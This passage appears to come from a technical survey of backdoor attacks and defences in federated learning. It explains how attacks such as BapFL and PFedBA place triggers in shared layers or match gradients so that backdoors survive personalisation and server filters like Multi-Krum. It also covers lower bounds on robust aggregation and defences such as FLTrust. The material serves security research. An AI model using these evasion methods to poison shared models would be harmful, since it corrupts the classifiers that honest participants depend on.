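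Against FedAvg with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the grid trigger had an attack success rate of 89.2 per cent and the blended cat trigger 97.5 per cent. With Ditto, the rates were only slightly lower, at 85.1 and 95.6 per cent. When Qin and colleagues lowered $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.01, the blended trigger succeeded slightly less often, but clean accuracy rose much more slowly during training. They write the penalty with the distance instead of its square, so their values of $\lambda$ don't correspond exactly to those above. FedEM gave no protection either, since its clients receive all the shared networks.

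Fine-tuning is the simplest form of personalisation. The clients train a shared model by FedAvg, and each then trains it further on its own data. Even 50 passes over the local data left the attack success rate unchanged in a small convolutional network. Qin and colleagues suggest that this is because each client has too few clean images to remove the backdoor. If those images hardly constrain the backdoor's parameters, more passes over them wouldn't help much.

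pFedMe, a method similar to Ditto, updates the shared model less often during local training, which gives the attacker fewer opportunities to insert a backdoor. It seemed more robust at first, but attack success rose by 15 per cent when Qin and colleagues doubled the local passes from three to six.

FedRep and FedBN, the two methods that clearly lowered attack success, share only part of the model. FedRep, like FedPer, keeps each client's classifier (the final layer) private. Under FedRep, the blended-trigger attack succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time and the other attacks less than 10 per cent. FedBN's clients share everything except the batch normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing between the other layers. Under FedBN with ResNet-18, all four attacks succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time.

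To see how FedRep stopped the backdoor, Qin and colleagues plotted the features that its shared layers computed. Most triggered images formed one tight cluster, so the shared layers had learned to recognise the trigger. But the honest clients' classifiers had trained only on clean images, so they had not learned to give that cluster the attacker's label. This protection would fail if clients also trained on a poisoned public dataset.

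FedBN's protection depends on how much clients' data differ. When Qin and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 evenly among clients, attack success rose, and with ResNet-18 FedBN no longer gave any protection. The clients still had private normalisation layers, but similar data had presumably made those layers similar. Keeping only those layers' learned scaling parameters private protected clients better than FedBN did, while keeping only the running averages private let attack success rise to 90 per cent on ResNet-18.

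Partial sharing also compared well with defences on the server. Against the blended trigger, Krum made FedAvg more robust but greatly reduced its clean accuracy. Multi-Krum, which averages the messages that Krum ranks best, kept the accuracy but did not stop the attack.

### Replacing the final layer after training

FedRep's success led Qin and colleagues to propose a defence called Simple-Tuning, which clients can add to any system after training. Each client resets its final layer to random values and retrains that layer on its own data, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. They compared this with continuing to train the existing final layer. The table gives attack success rates (%) on CIFAR-10 for models trained with FedAvg.

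| Network | Trigger | No treatment | Final layer trained further | Final layer replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Grid | 89.2 | 90.1 | 39.3 |
| ResNet-18 | Blended | 97.5 | 97.4 | 47.2 |
| Small convolutional | Grid | 76.5 | 71.0 | 6.4 |
| Small convolutional | Blended | 76.7 | 77.1 | 13.8 |

Both treatments train the same layer on clean local data, so the starting values probably explain most of the difference. Further training leaves the link between trigger and label in place, but a layer trained from scratch on clean data has no examples from which to learn that link. Replacing the layer also raised average clean accuracy by 1.6 to 3 points, perhaps because the new classifiers suited each client's mix of classes.

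More than a third of the attacks on ResNet-18 still worked. The new final layer was trained only on clean images, so the rest of the backdoor must have been in the layers below. Those layers probably gave some triggered images features much like those of the attacker's target class, so the new final layer labelled them as that class.

### Putting the whole backdoor in the shared layers

An attacker can produce this effect deliberately. In an ordinary backdoor attack, the malicious client trains its whole network on triggered images, and the part of the backdoor learned by its private classifier never leaves the client. To avoid this, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *BapFL*, train the malicious client's classifier on clean images only. They then hold it fixed and train the shared layers until triggered images have the features of the target class. If the target is "truck", an honest client's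 classifier receives truck-like features from a triggered image and labels it a truck, as it would a real one.

Honest clients with different data have different classifiers, so features that one classifier labels as a truck may get a different label from another. BapFL therefore adds random noise to the attacker's classifier at each training step, to make the false features work with a range of classifiers. The attacker needs no information about the other clients, but it must be able to change the training procedure on its own device.

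Ye and colleagues tested BapFL mainly on FedPer, with two malicious clients out of 50. It succeeded 94.2 per cent of the time on MNIST, 80.9 per cent on Fashion-MNIST and 58.9 per cent on CIFAR-10. The best existing attack, in which malicious clients multiply their updates by five, had a success rate 36 to 57 percentage points lower. The table compares BapFL with an ordinary backdoor attack on MNIST, under several defences.

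| Defence | Ordinary attack (%) | BapFL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond private layers | 14.4 | 94.2 |
| Limit on update length (strictest) | 6.6 | 46.1 |
| Median | 6.7 | 46.8 |
| Multi-Krum | 0.5 | 9.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 11.8 | 94.6 |
| Simple-Tuning | 5.1 | 88.7 |

Simple-Tuning almost stopped working against BapFL because it replaces a layer that the attack doesn't need. Multi-Krum worked best until the attackers limited how far training on triggered images could move their shared layers. This adaptive attack raised BapFL's success rate under Multi-Krum from 9.2 to 70.6 per cent.

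These tests favoured the attackers. Only five clients took part in each round, and once the attack began, these always included both malicious clients, although they made up only 4 per cent of the federation. With one malicious client in each round, the success rate was still 89.7 per cent on MNIST and 53.5 per cent on CIFAR-10. The attack remained effective when the attackers joined every eighth round, but its success rate dropped sharply when they joined every sixteenth.

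BapFL was less effective when the clients' data was more skewed. In the most skewed split, it succeeded 46.8 per cent of the time on MNIST and 18.3 per cent on CIFAR-10, compared with nearly 100 and 68.3 per cent in the most even one. Ye and colleagues attribute this to greater differences between the clients' classifiers. Some of the protection may also arise because, with very skewed data, many clients have few or no images of the target class. A classifier trained without images of trucks will rarely predict "truck", so it will usually resist the trigger but also miss real trucks.

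### Triggers that clean training reinforces

BapFL gets round private layers. Lyu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Lurking in the shadows*, attack the other form of protection as well, by choosing a trigger that local training does not erase. One small step of training on clean data, with step size $\eta$, changes the model's error on the backdoor task by approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{backdoor}} \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{clean}}^{\top}\, g_{\text{backdoor}}$$

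where each $g$ is the gradient of that task's error with respect to the parameters. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, clean training weakens the backdoor. If they are at right angles, it has no effect, which may be roughly what happened in Qin and colleagues' 50 passes of fine-tuning. If they point the same way, every step of clean training strengthens the backdoor.

In Lyu and colleagues' attack, PFedBA, the malicious clients adjust the trigger's pixels as well as the model. They first look for a pattern that the current model already tends to give the target label, then refine it so that the gradient on triggered images resembles the gradient on clean ones. An honest client that later trains on its own clean images therefore keeps the backdoor working. The poisoned updates also differ less from honest ones, which makes them harder for the server to filter.

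Lyu and colleagues tested ten personalised methods with 100 clients, ten of them malicious. Ten clients took part in each round. The table shows how often, in per cent, honest clients' personal models gave the attacker's label. In the ordinary attack, malicious clients trained on a fixed trigger and sent the result. Neural Cleanse, a defence that runs on the client, tries to reconstruct a trigger from the model so that the client can remove it.

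| Data | Attack | Defence | Fine-tuning | Ditto | FedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | None | 49.6 | 38.6 | 29.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | Multi-Krum | 10.5 | 10.6 | 23.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | PFedBA | None | 97.4 | 94.6 | 93.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | PFedBA | Multi-Krum | 98.1 | 97.4 | 91.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | PFedBA | Neural Cleanse | 77.0 | 74.7 | 77.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | None | 43.7 | 60.2 | 59.8 |
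| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | Multi-Krum | 34.5 | 25.1 | 11.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | PFedBA | None | 98.7 | 99.7 | 99.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | PFedBA | Multi-Krum | 98.0 | 98.2 | 99.2 |

Without any attack, the models gave the attacker's label for about 10 per cent of triggered images on Fashion-MNIST and 7 to 8 per cent on CIFAR-10. Multi-Krum stopped the ordinary attack completely on Fashion-MNIST for fine-tuning and Ditto, leaving its success rate no higher than this baseline. It had almost no effect on PFedBA, even though PFedBA's attackers did not know which defence they faced. PFedBA also left clean accuracy almost unchanged. On these two datasets, it succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time when 5 per cent of clients were malicious.

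FedRep did much worse against the ordinary attack in Lyu and colleagues' tests than in Qin and colleagues' tests. The attack's success rate against FedRep was 59.8 per cent on CIFAR-10, higher than against fine-tuning, and 84.9 per cent on CIFAR-100. Lyu and colleagues used ten times the proportion of malicious clients and a larger trigger. A private classifier may therefore protect well against a rare attacker but poorly when a tenth of clients are malicious, even if the attack isn't designed to defeat it.

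PFedBA's trigger also resembles an adversarial example, since the attackers fit it to a model that has not yet learned the backdoor. It replaces a square in the middle of the image, covering about 6 per cent of a CIFAR-10 image and 13 per cent of a Fashion-MNIST one. Part of the attack's success may come from features that any model trained on the task would respond to, and no amount of clean training would remove those. But this can't be the whole explanation, because when Lyu and colleagues left out the gradient matching and kept the rest, success against FedRep on Fashion-MNIST fell from over 87 per cent to under 27 per cent in tests with two server defences.

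Later attacks also use triggers suited to personalised models. *Bad-PFL* (ICLR 2025) builds its trigger from features of natural images, so a client that trains on such images keeps learning the features the backdoor relies on. *DCInject* (2026) alters an image's frequencies, the coarse and fine patterns that make it up, and reports higher success rates than earlier attacks on personalised systems while maintaining accuracy on clean images. Researchers have also begun to design defences for these systems. *BDPFL* (2025), for example, proposes one based on distillation.

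### Choosing what to keep private

A private final layer is still worth having against an attacker who controls very few clients and can change their data but not their software. A phone maker that locks its training code might reasonably assume its attackers are this limited. Qin and colleagues' results support FedRep in this case, and Simple-Tuning offers weaker protection to a federation that has already trained a single model. Neither method is enough in an open federation, where participants run their own code and so have the control over training that BapFL and PFedBA require.

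The evidence for private normalisation layers is less clear. Ye and colleagues found that FedBN gave negligible protection, contrary to Qin and colleagues. This may be because Ye and colleagues' attackers took part far more often, or because their networks had no normalisation layers, since their description mentions none. In Lyu and colleagues' tests without defences, 11 of the 14 FedBN results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are identical to those for fine-tuning, down to the decimal. Clients may have ended up with the same models under both methods, so we can't tell from these results whether FedBN keeps backdoors out.

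On average, a private classifier lowers accuracy only slightly. Without attackers, Lyu and colleagues' FedRep clients were 2.6 points less accurate than fine-tuned clients on Fashion-MNIST and 1.6 points less accurate on N-BaIoT, a set of network traffic from household devices. They were 1.9 points more accurate on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 points more accurate on CIFAR-100.

Keeping more layers private gives more protection but reduces clean accuracy. Ye and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by varying how many layers of an 11-layer network the clients shared. Going from seven shared layers to six cut the success of the older attacks by over 40 per cent and clean accuracy by about one point, although BapFL still worked more than half the time. Sharing only four or five layers weakened the attacks further, but clean accuracy fell substantially.

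None of these studies reports accuracy separately for clients with little data, who probably lose the most accuracy. The final layer of a standard ResNet-18 has 5,130 parameters for ten classes. In Qin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, a client had about 500 images on average to train this layer, but a small clinic might have 50, all from three of the ten classes. Its private classifier could learn those three but would have almost no basis for recognising the other seven. Tests that use the same mix of classes for training and testing would not reveal this, because the clinic's test images would come from the same three classes.

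Such a clinic could accept the shared classifier and rely on the server to filter out malicious updates, but PFedBA got past all the server defences that Lyu and colleagues tested. The clinic could also borrow a classifier from a few partners it trusts, but together they would need enough clean data to cover all ten classes.

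## Why differences between honest clients hide malicious ones

PFedBA got past the server's filters partly because its poisoned updates resembled honest ones. Any attacker can imitate honest clients more easily when those clients differ widely, because the server then has to accept unusual messages. This is the most general argument against the claim that diversity protects a federation, since it applies to every rule the server might use.

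### Two cases that look the same

Suppose ten clients each report a number, and the server has to estimate the average of the honest clients' numbers. Eight report 0 and two report 1. Two of the ten are known to be malicious, but not which two.

If the malicious clients are the two that reported 1, the honest mean is 0. If they are instead two of the eight that reported 0, the honest clients sent six 0s and two 1s, and the honest mean is 0.25. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so it must give the same estimate. An estimate of 0.125 is off by 0.125 in both cases, and any other estimate is further off in one of them.

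None of the familiar rules is accurate in both cases. The median and Krum both return 0, which is correct in the first case but off by 0.25 in the second. The plain average returns 0.2, which is off by 0.2 in the first case and 0.05 in the second.

More generally, if $f$ of $n$ clients are malicious and an equally large group differs from the rest by $D$, the server can't avoid an error of

$$\frac{D}{2}\cdot\frac{f}{n-f}$$

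in at least one case. With $D = 1$ and ten clients, this is 0.06 for one attacker and 0.33 for four. The error also grows in proportion to $D$, so honest clients that differ twice as much give the attacker twice as much room. If the server knew that honest clients always agree, it could rule out the second case and answer 0 with confidence.

### A limit on every training method

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, turned this argument into a theorem about training. Client $i$ has its own error function $f_i$, and the aim is to find one shared model $x$ that minimises $f$, the average over the set $H$ of honest clients. The theorem assumes that honest gradients differ from their mean by a limited amount:

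$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} \lVert \nabla f_i(x) - \nabla f(x) \rVert^2 \le \zeta^2$$

For any training method, there are then error functions for which the final model $\hat x$ has an expected squared gradient of at least

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla f(\hat x) \rVert^2 \ge \frac{\delta\, \zeta^2}{4}$$

where $\delta$ is the share of malicious clients. The gradient is zero at the best model, so this means that training ends in the wrong place. Doubling the spread $\zeta$ doubles the length of the remaining gradient, as does having four times as many attackers.

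The proof again uses two cases. In one, every client is honest, but a share $\delta$ of them have data that favour a different model. In the other, those same clients are malicious and only pretend to have such data. The best model differs between the cases, but the server receives the same functions in both, so further training can't help distinguish them.

The theorem describes the worst case, so some federations may suffer less. It also has an important exception when one model can fit every honest client's data perfectly. All the honest gradients then reach zero at the same point, so attackers become easier to spot towards the end of training. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can reach the best model in this case if attackers are few enough. Large neural networks often come close to fitting the data this well.

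Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, allow the spread to grow with the average gradient. They replace $\zeta^2$ with $G^2 + B^2 \lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert^2$, which also covers simple tasks such as fitting a straight line, where no fixed limit on the spread need exist. For smooth, bowl-shaped error functions, they prove that a method can guarantee a final error of $\varepsilon$ only if

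$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2} \quad\text{and}\quad \varepsilon \ge \frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\cdot G^2$$

where $f$ is now the number of malicious clients and $\mu$ measures how steeply the error rises around its lowest point. When $B = 0$, the server can tolerate any minority of attackers. When $B^2 = 2$, it can tolerate only less than a quarter. With four attackers among 20 clients, the middle fraction is 1/3 for $B = 0$ and 1 for $B^2 = 2$, and it grows without limit as $B^2$ approaches 3.

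Allouah and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on MNIST with ten honest clients, each holding images of only one digit, and up to nine attackers that reversed the sign of their gradients. Four robust rules all failed once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious. This fits the theory but doesn't prove that every other rule would have failed at the same point.

### Robust rules that ignore honest clients

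Robust rules can lower accuracy even when nobody attacks. Karimireddy and colleagues trained 20 honest clients on a version of MNIST in which some digits were much rarer than others. When they divided the images by digit, plain averaging reached 98.8 per cent accuracy, but Krum reached only 89.9, the geometric median 82.6 and the ordinary median 80.4. All four methods reached at least 97.7 per cent when the data were evenly divided. The robust rules had mostly ignored the clients with rare digits.

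An attacker can exploit this without sending anything false. In the mimic attack, every malicious client copies the same honest client, much as HIPS does with predictions. The server can't filter out the copies without also removing the original. With five malicious clients out of 25 and skewed data, accuracy was 37.3 per cent for Krum, 64.3 for the median and 78.9 for the geometric median, compared with 92.7 for plain averaging. With evenly divided data, all four stayed above 90 per cent.

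Researchers have tried to make the messages more alike before aggregating them. Bucketing, a method from Karimireddy and colleagues, puts clients into random groups and averages each group's messages. Groups of two halve the variance between honest messages, but one attacker can corrupt its group's average, so the share of false messages may double.

*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) replaces each message with the average of its $n-f$ nearest neighbours, including itself. In the ten-client example, the 0s stay at 0 and each 1 becomes 0.25, the average of two 1s and six 0s. The median is still 0, so the server still cannot tell which case it faces.

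The same paper measures a rule by a coefficient $\kappa$, the largest possible ratio of its squared error to the variance of the honest messages. No rule can have a $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f)$, and the ten-client example shows why. If the eight clients that reported 0 are the honest ones, their variance is zero, so a rule with a finite $\kappa$ must output 0. If two of those eight are malicious instead, this output has a squared error of 0.0625, a third of the honest variance of 0.1875. With $f = 2$ and $n = 10$, $f/(n-2f)$ is also a third.

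Mixing still helped considerably in practice. The table shows the lowest accuracy (%) across five attacks when the MNIST data was strongly skewed and four of the 17 clients were malicious.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |
| Median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |

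Plain averaging without attackers reached 98.0 per cent accuracy, so even the best combination lost 19 points. These figures somewhat overstate performance, because each is the highest accuracy a run reached during training.

### Skewed data weaken backdoors and defences

For backdoors, data heterogeneity can also work against the attacker. *Curse or Redemption?* tests this on CIFAR-10, on handwritten characters and on tweets that a model sorts into positive and negative. It limits each client to at most $c$ of the $C$ classes and measures heterogeneity as

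$$1 - \frac{c-1}{C-1}$$

On CIFAR-10, this index is 0 if clients may hold all ten classes, 0.56 if they may hold five, and 1 if each holds only one. In every round, half the clients were malicious and added a trigger to half of their training examples. Each setting was run ten times with different data for the attackers. As the index rose, the median attack success rate fell sharply and the results became less predictable. The study's explanation is that a client with few classes learns very strong features for them, which can drown out the trigger.

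Half the clients were malicious, so no robust aggregation rule could have offered a guarantee. The experiment mainly measured how well a backdoor survived training, and the attackers did not have to hide from a filter.

The same study also found ways for attackers to benefit from heterogeneity. When they poisoned only the last batch of each round of local training, so that less training on clean data followed, the attack worked much better on skewed data. On the handwritten characters, they needed to poison only 0.2 per cent of all training data. Attackers also did better when their mix of classes resembled the whole federation's. When the server misled them about the federation's mix, their average success rate fell from 80 to 46 per cent.

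Most importantly for defence, skewed data made honest clients look suspicious. The study compared the final layer of each client's model with that of the previous shared model. As the data became more skewed, honest clients' layers became less similar to the shared one, sometimes less similar than backdoored clients' layers. A server that removed the least similar clients could therefore remove honest ones and keep attackers.

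The *SoK* benchmark by Zhang and colleagues is a broader check, testing 15 attacks against 17 defences with both even and moderately skewed data. The effect of skewed data on backdoors depended on the attack. BadNets, in which every attacker uses the whole trigger, succeeded more often with skewed data in all four combinations of dataset and training method. The distributed backdoor attack, which splits the trigger among the attackers, succeeded less often in three of the four. *Curse or Redemption?* used this distributed attack in its main experiments, which may partly explain why heterogeneity seemed so protective there.

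The results also depend on the server's rule. The table gives the average success rate (%) on MNIST over the benchmark's data-poisoning attacks, which include backdoors and label flipping. In FedSGD, clients send a gradient after every step, while in FedOpt they train for several steps first, as in FedAvg. FLAME groups similar updates, limits their length and adds noise. FLTrust compares updates with one the server computes from its own clean data.

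| Rule | FedSGD, even | FedSGD, skewed | FedOpt, even | FedOpt, skewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 77.7 | 62.5 | 90.9 | 75.7 |
| Krum | 11.7 | 39.0 | 20.0 | 45.8 |
| Multi-Krum | 11.8 | 44.4 | 19.0 | 54.6 |
| Bulyan | 10.6 | 22.1 | 19.9 | 58.7 |
| FLAME | 11.8 | 30.3 | 6.3 | 40.3 |
| FLTrust | 20.1 | 20.4 | 21.0 | 13.8 |

In line with *Curse or Redemption?*, skewed data lowered attack success by about 15 points when the server took a plain average. Attack success also fell under rules that had hardly worked on even data, such as the trimmed mean. But it at least doubled under Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan and FLAME, which had worked well on even data. Skewed data therefore seem to weaken the backdoor but weaken these defences more.

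The benchmark's results are less mixed for attacks that aim to ruin the whole model. On MNIST, every defence had lower accuracy under attack when the data were skewed. With FedSGD, for example, the median fell from 91.9 to 52.3 per cent. Skew alone can't explain such a large loss, because average accuracy without an attack fell only from 96.9 to 93.7 per cent.

One defence in the benchmark, FoolsGold, is designed to benefit from diversity. It assumes that honest clients send updates that differ from each other, while colluding attackers send similar ones. On MNIST, skewed data lowered the average success rate of data-poisoning attacks against it from 58.4 to 21.7 per cent with FedSGD, and from 76.0 to 35.5 per cent with FedOpt. But with skewed data, its ordinary accuracy under these attacks was only 62.4 per cent with FedSGD and 24.8 per cent with FedOpt, so the server had lost much of the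 useful information in honest clients' updates.

### From different data to different architectures

The two-case argument depends on how far apart honest messages are, whatever the cause. If a transformer and a small convolutional network give different predictions for the same image, the server has the same difficulty spotting malicious clients as it does with two networks of the same architecture trained on different data.

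In federated distillation, the argument applies to each public image separately. Suppose two of ten clients are malicious, and eight give "cat" a probability of 0.9 while two give it 0.1. The honest clients' average is 0.9 if the two low clients are malicious, but 0.7 if two of the high ones are. The server receives the same predictions in both cases, so its estimate must be off by at least 0.1 in one of them. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, this unavoidable error can't exceed 0.125 with two attackers in ten, however different the networks are.

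The theorems about training are harder to apply here because they assume that clients send gradients for one shared model. In federated distillation, clients train their own models on combined predictions. An unavoidable error in those predictions still gives each client a slightly wrong label to learn from, but how much this harms its model depends on the network and on its private data.

It is also unclear whether mixing architectures increases disagreement enough to matter. Chang and colleagues' shopping experiment doesn't show that mixing increased disagreement overall. In their mixed federation, the clients with the smallest network were about 11 points less accurate than the others, so a small network and a larger one must have disagreed on at least about 11 per cent of shoppers. But two clients that are each 89 per cent accurate can disagree on up to 22 per cent, even if they have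 the same architecture.

Horus's assumption that different architectures give attackers more cover is therefore an inference from the theory. A researcher could check it by comparing the variance of predictions on the public images across ten different networks with the variance across ten copies of one network, the same setup suggested earlier for adversarial examples.

A 20 per cent increase in variance would raise the unavoidable error by only about 10 per cent, because the error grows with the square root of the variance. Going from two attackers in ten to four raises it more than two and a half times. The effect of the extra variance would also be uneven, because all good models agree on easy images. Attackers would be best hidden on images that only some of the architectures can recognise.

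### Comparing clients with their own past

A server can try to reduce its uncertainty by looking at more than one round. ExpGuard does this by giving each client a weight based on its record. Another method, centred clipping, starts from the previous round's combined update $v$ and limits how far each new message $x_i$ can pull away from it:

$$v' = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - v)\,\min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert x_i - v \rVert}\right)$$

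In the ten-client example, with $v = 0$ and a limit $\tau$ of 0.5, each report of 1 counts as 0.5 and the server computes 0.1. Unusual honest clients therefore keep some influence. A report of 1,000 would also count as 0.5, so attackers gain nothing by exaggerating beyond the limit.

Centred clipping had 91.5 per cent accuracy under the mimic attack on skewed data in Karimireddy and colleagues' test, far above the other robust rules. But in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, its average accuracy under model poisoning on skewed MNIST with FedSGD was 46.8 per cent, no better than a plain average's 47.0 per cent. The two tests used different attacks, and the right clipping threshold $\tau$ depends on how much honest clients differ, which the server doesn't know in advance.

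Defences that keep a record of each client can catch one that changes its behaviour or repeatedly sends odd messages, but they need stable identities and regular participation. They can't tell whether a client that has reported 1 since the first round is honest or malicious, because its history looks the same in both cases. The lower bound holds even if the server remembers everything it has received.

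*Curse or Redemption?* proposes a simpler use of history, making each client wait before it can take part again. Attack success on CIFAR-10 fell from 83 per cent with a minimum gap of 10 rounds to 23 per cent with a gap of 20. However, the study lists 200 clients for CIFAR-10 and 20 per round, so with a gap of 20 the server would have run out of eligible clients after ten rounds. Some rounds presumably had fewer clients, which makes it hard to know whether the longer gap itself caused the drop.

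### Grouping similar clients

The server can also avoid deciding whether the two clients that reported 1 are honest or malicious. Instead of training one model for everyone, it could put those two in their own group and train a separate model for them. That model would suit their data if they are honest, and if they are malicious, they would harm only each other.

Grouping clients works only if honest clients are the majority in every group. With 20 clients in four groups of five, three attackers can become the majority in a group by imitating its members. Smaller groups also have less data to learn from, and a client with unusual data may end up almost alone in its group.

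Grouping clients by architecture would be simple if they disclosed their architectures, but some join systems like FedMD because they want to keep their designs private. An attacker could also claim to use whichever architecture has the fewest honest users, just as it could lie about its device size in submodel training.

Some defences, such as Auror and SignGuard, sort clients into clusters and keep only the largest one. They produce a single model, so they can discard an honest minority, as the median does. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, SignGuard's average accuracy under model poisoning on MNIST with FedSGD fell from 72.2 per cent on even data to 54.7 on skewed data.

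### Checking clients against trusted data

Clean data on the server provide information that the clients' messages lack. FLTrust trains on a small clean dataset to compute the server's own update $g_0$. It gives client $i$ a score $S_i$ equal to the cosine similarity between the client's update $g_i$ and $g_0$, or zero if the cosine is negative. It then scales every update to the length of $g_0$ and takes a weighted average:

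$$g = \frac{1}{\sum_j S_j} \sum_i S_i\, \frac{\lVert g_0 \rVert}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\, g_i$$

If the server's update is (1, 0), a client that sends (30, 40) gets a score of 0.6, and its update shrinks to (0.6, 0.8). A client that sends (−50, 0) has no influence. The rule doesn't need an honest majority because it compares each client's update with the server's rather than with other clients' updates.

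In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, FLTrust had the highest accuracy of any defence against model poisoning on skewed MNIST data, with 88.3 per cent under FedSGD and 90.8 per cent under FedOpt, compared with 81.1 and 74.5 per cent for the next best. They attribute this partly to the server's data coming from the same distribution as the clients', which may be hard to arrange in practice.

Accuracy on clean data doesn't reveal a backdoor, so *Fisher Calibration for Backdoor-Robust Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, by Huang, Ye and colleagues, measures how strongly a model's predictions depend on each parameter, first on the client's data and then on a few clean validation examples. The method gives less weight to clients whose two measurements differ greatly.

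Honest clients with unusual data can also have large differences, so this method doesn't fully separate them from attackers. It also reduces suspicious clients' weight only mildly. Suspicion scores are limited to between 0 and 1, so on the usual readings of the weighting function, the most suspicious client keeps at least 37 per cent of the weight of the least suspicious one. Huang and colleagues also change how clients train, but a malicious client can ignore that change.

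In *Curse or Redemption?*, the server retrains each client's model on trusted data before averaging. This cut attack success from 76 to 26 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 96 to 21 per cent on handwritten characters. The server's dataset was a tenth the size of the full training set. For CIFAR-10, that is about 5,000 images, the same number that 20 average clients hold together. The server must also see each client's model separately, which rules out encryption that reveals only the combined update.

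FLTrust can't compare updates from different architectures, but a server can check any network's predictions against labelled examples, as FedGEMS does. Both methods need trusted data that covers the kinds of data honest clients train on. If a group of hospitals builds its trusted dataset from common diseases, the server may give no weight to the one hospital that treats a rare disease.
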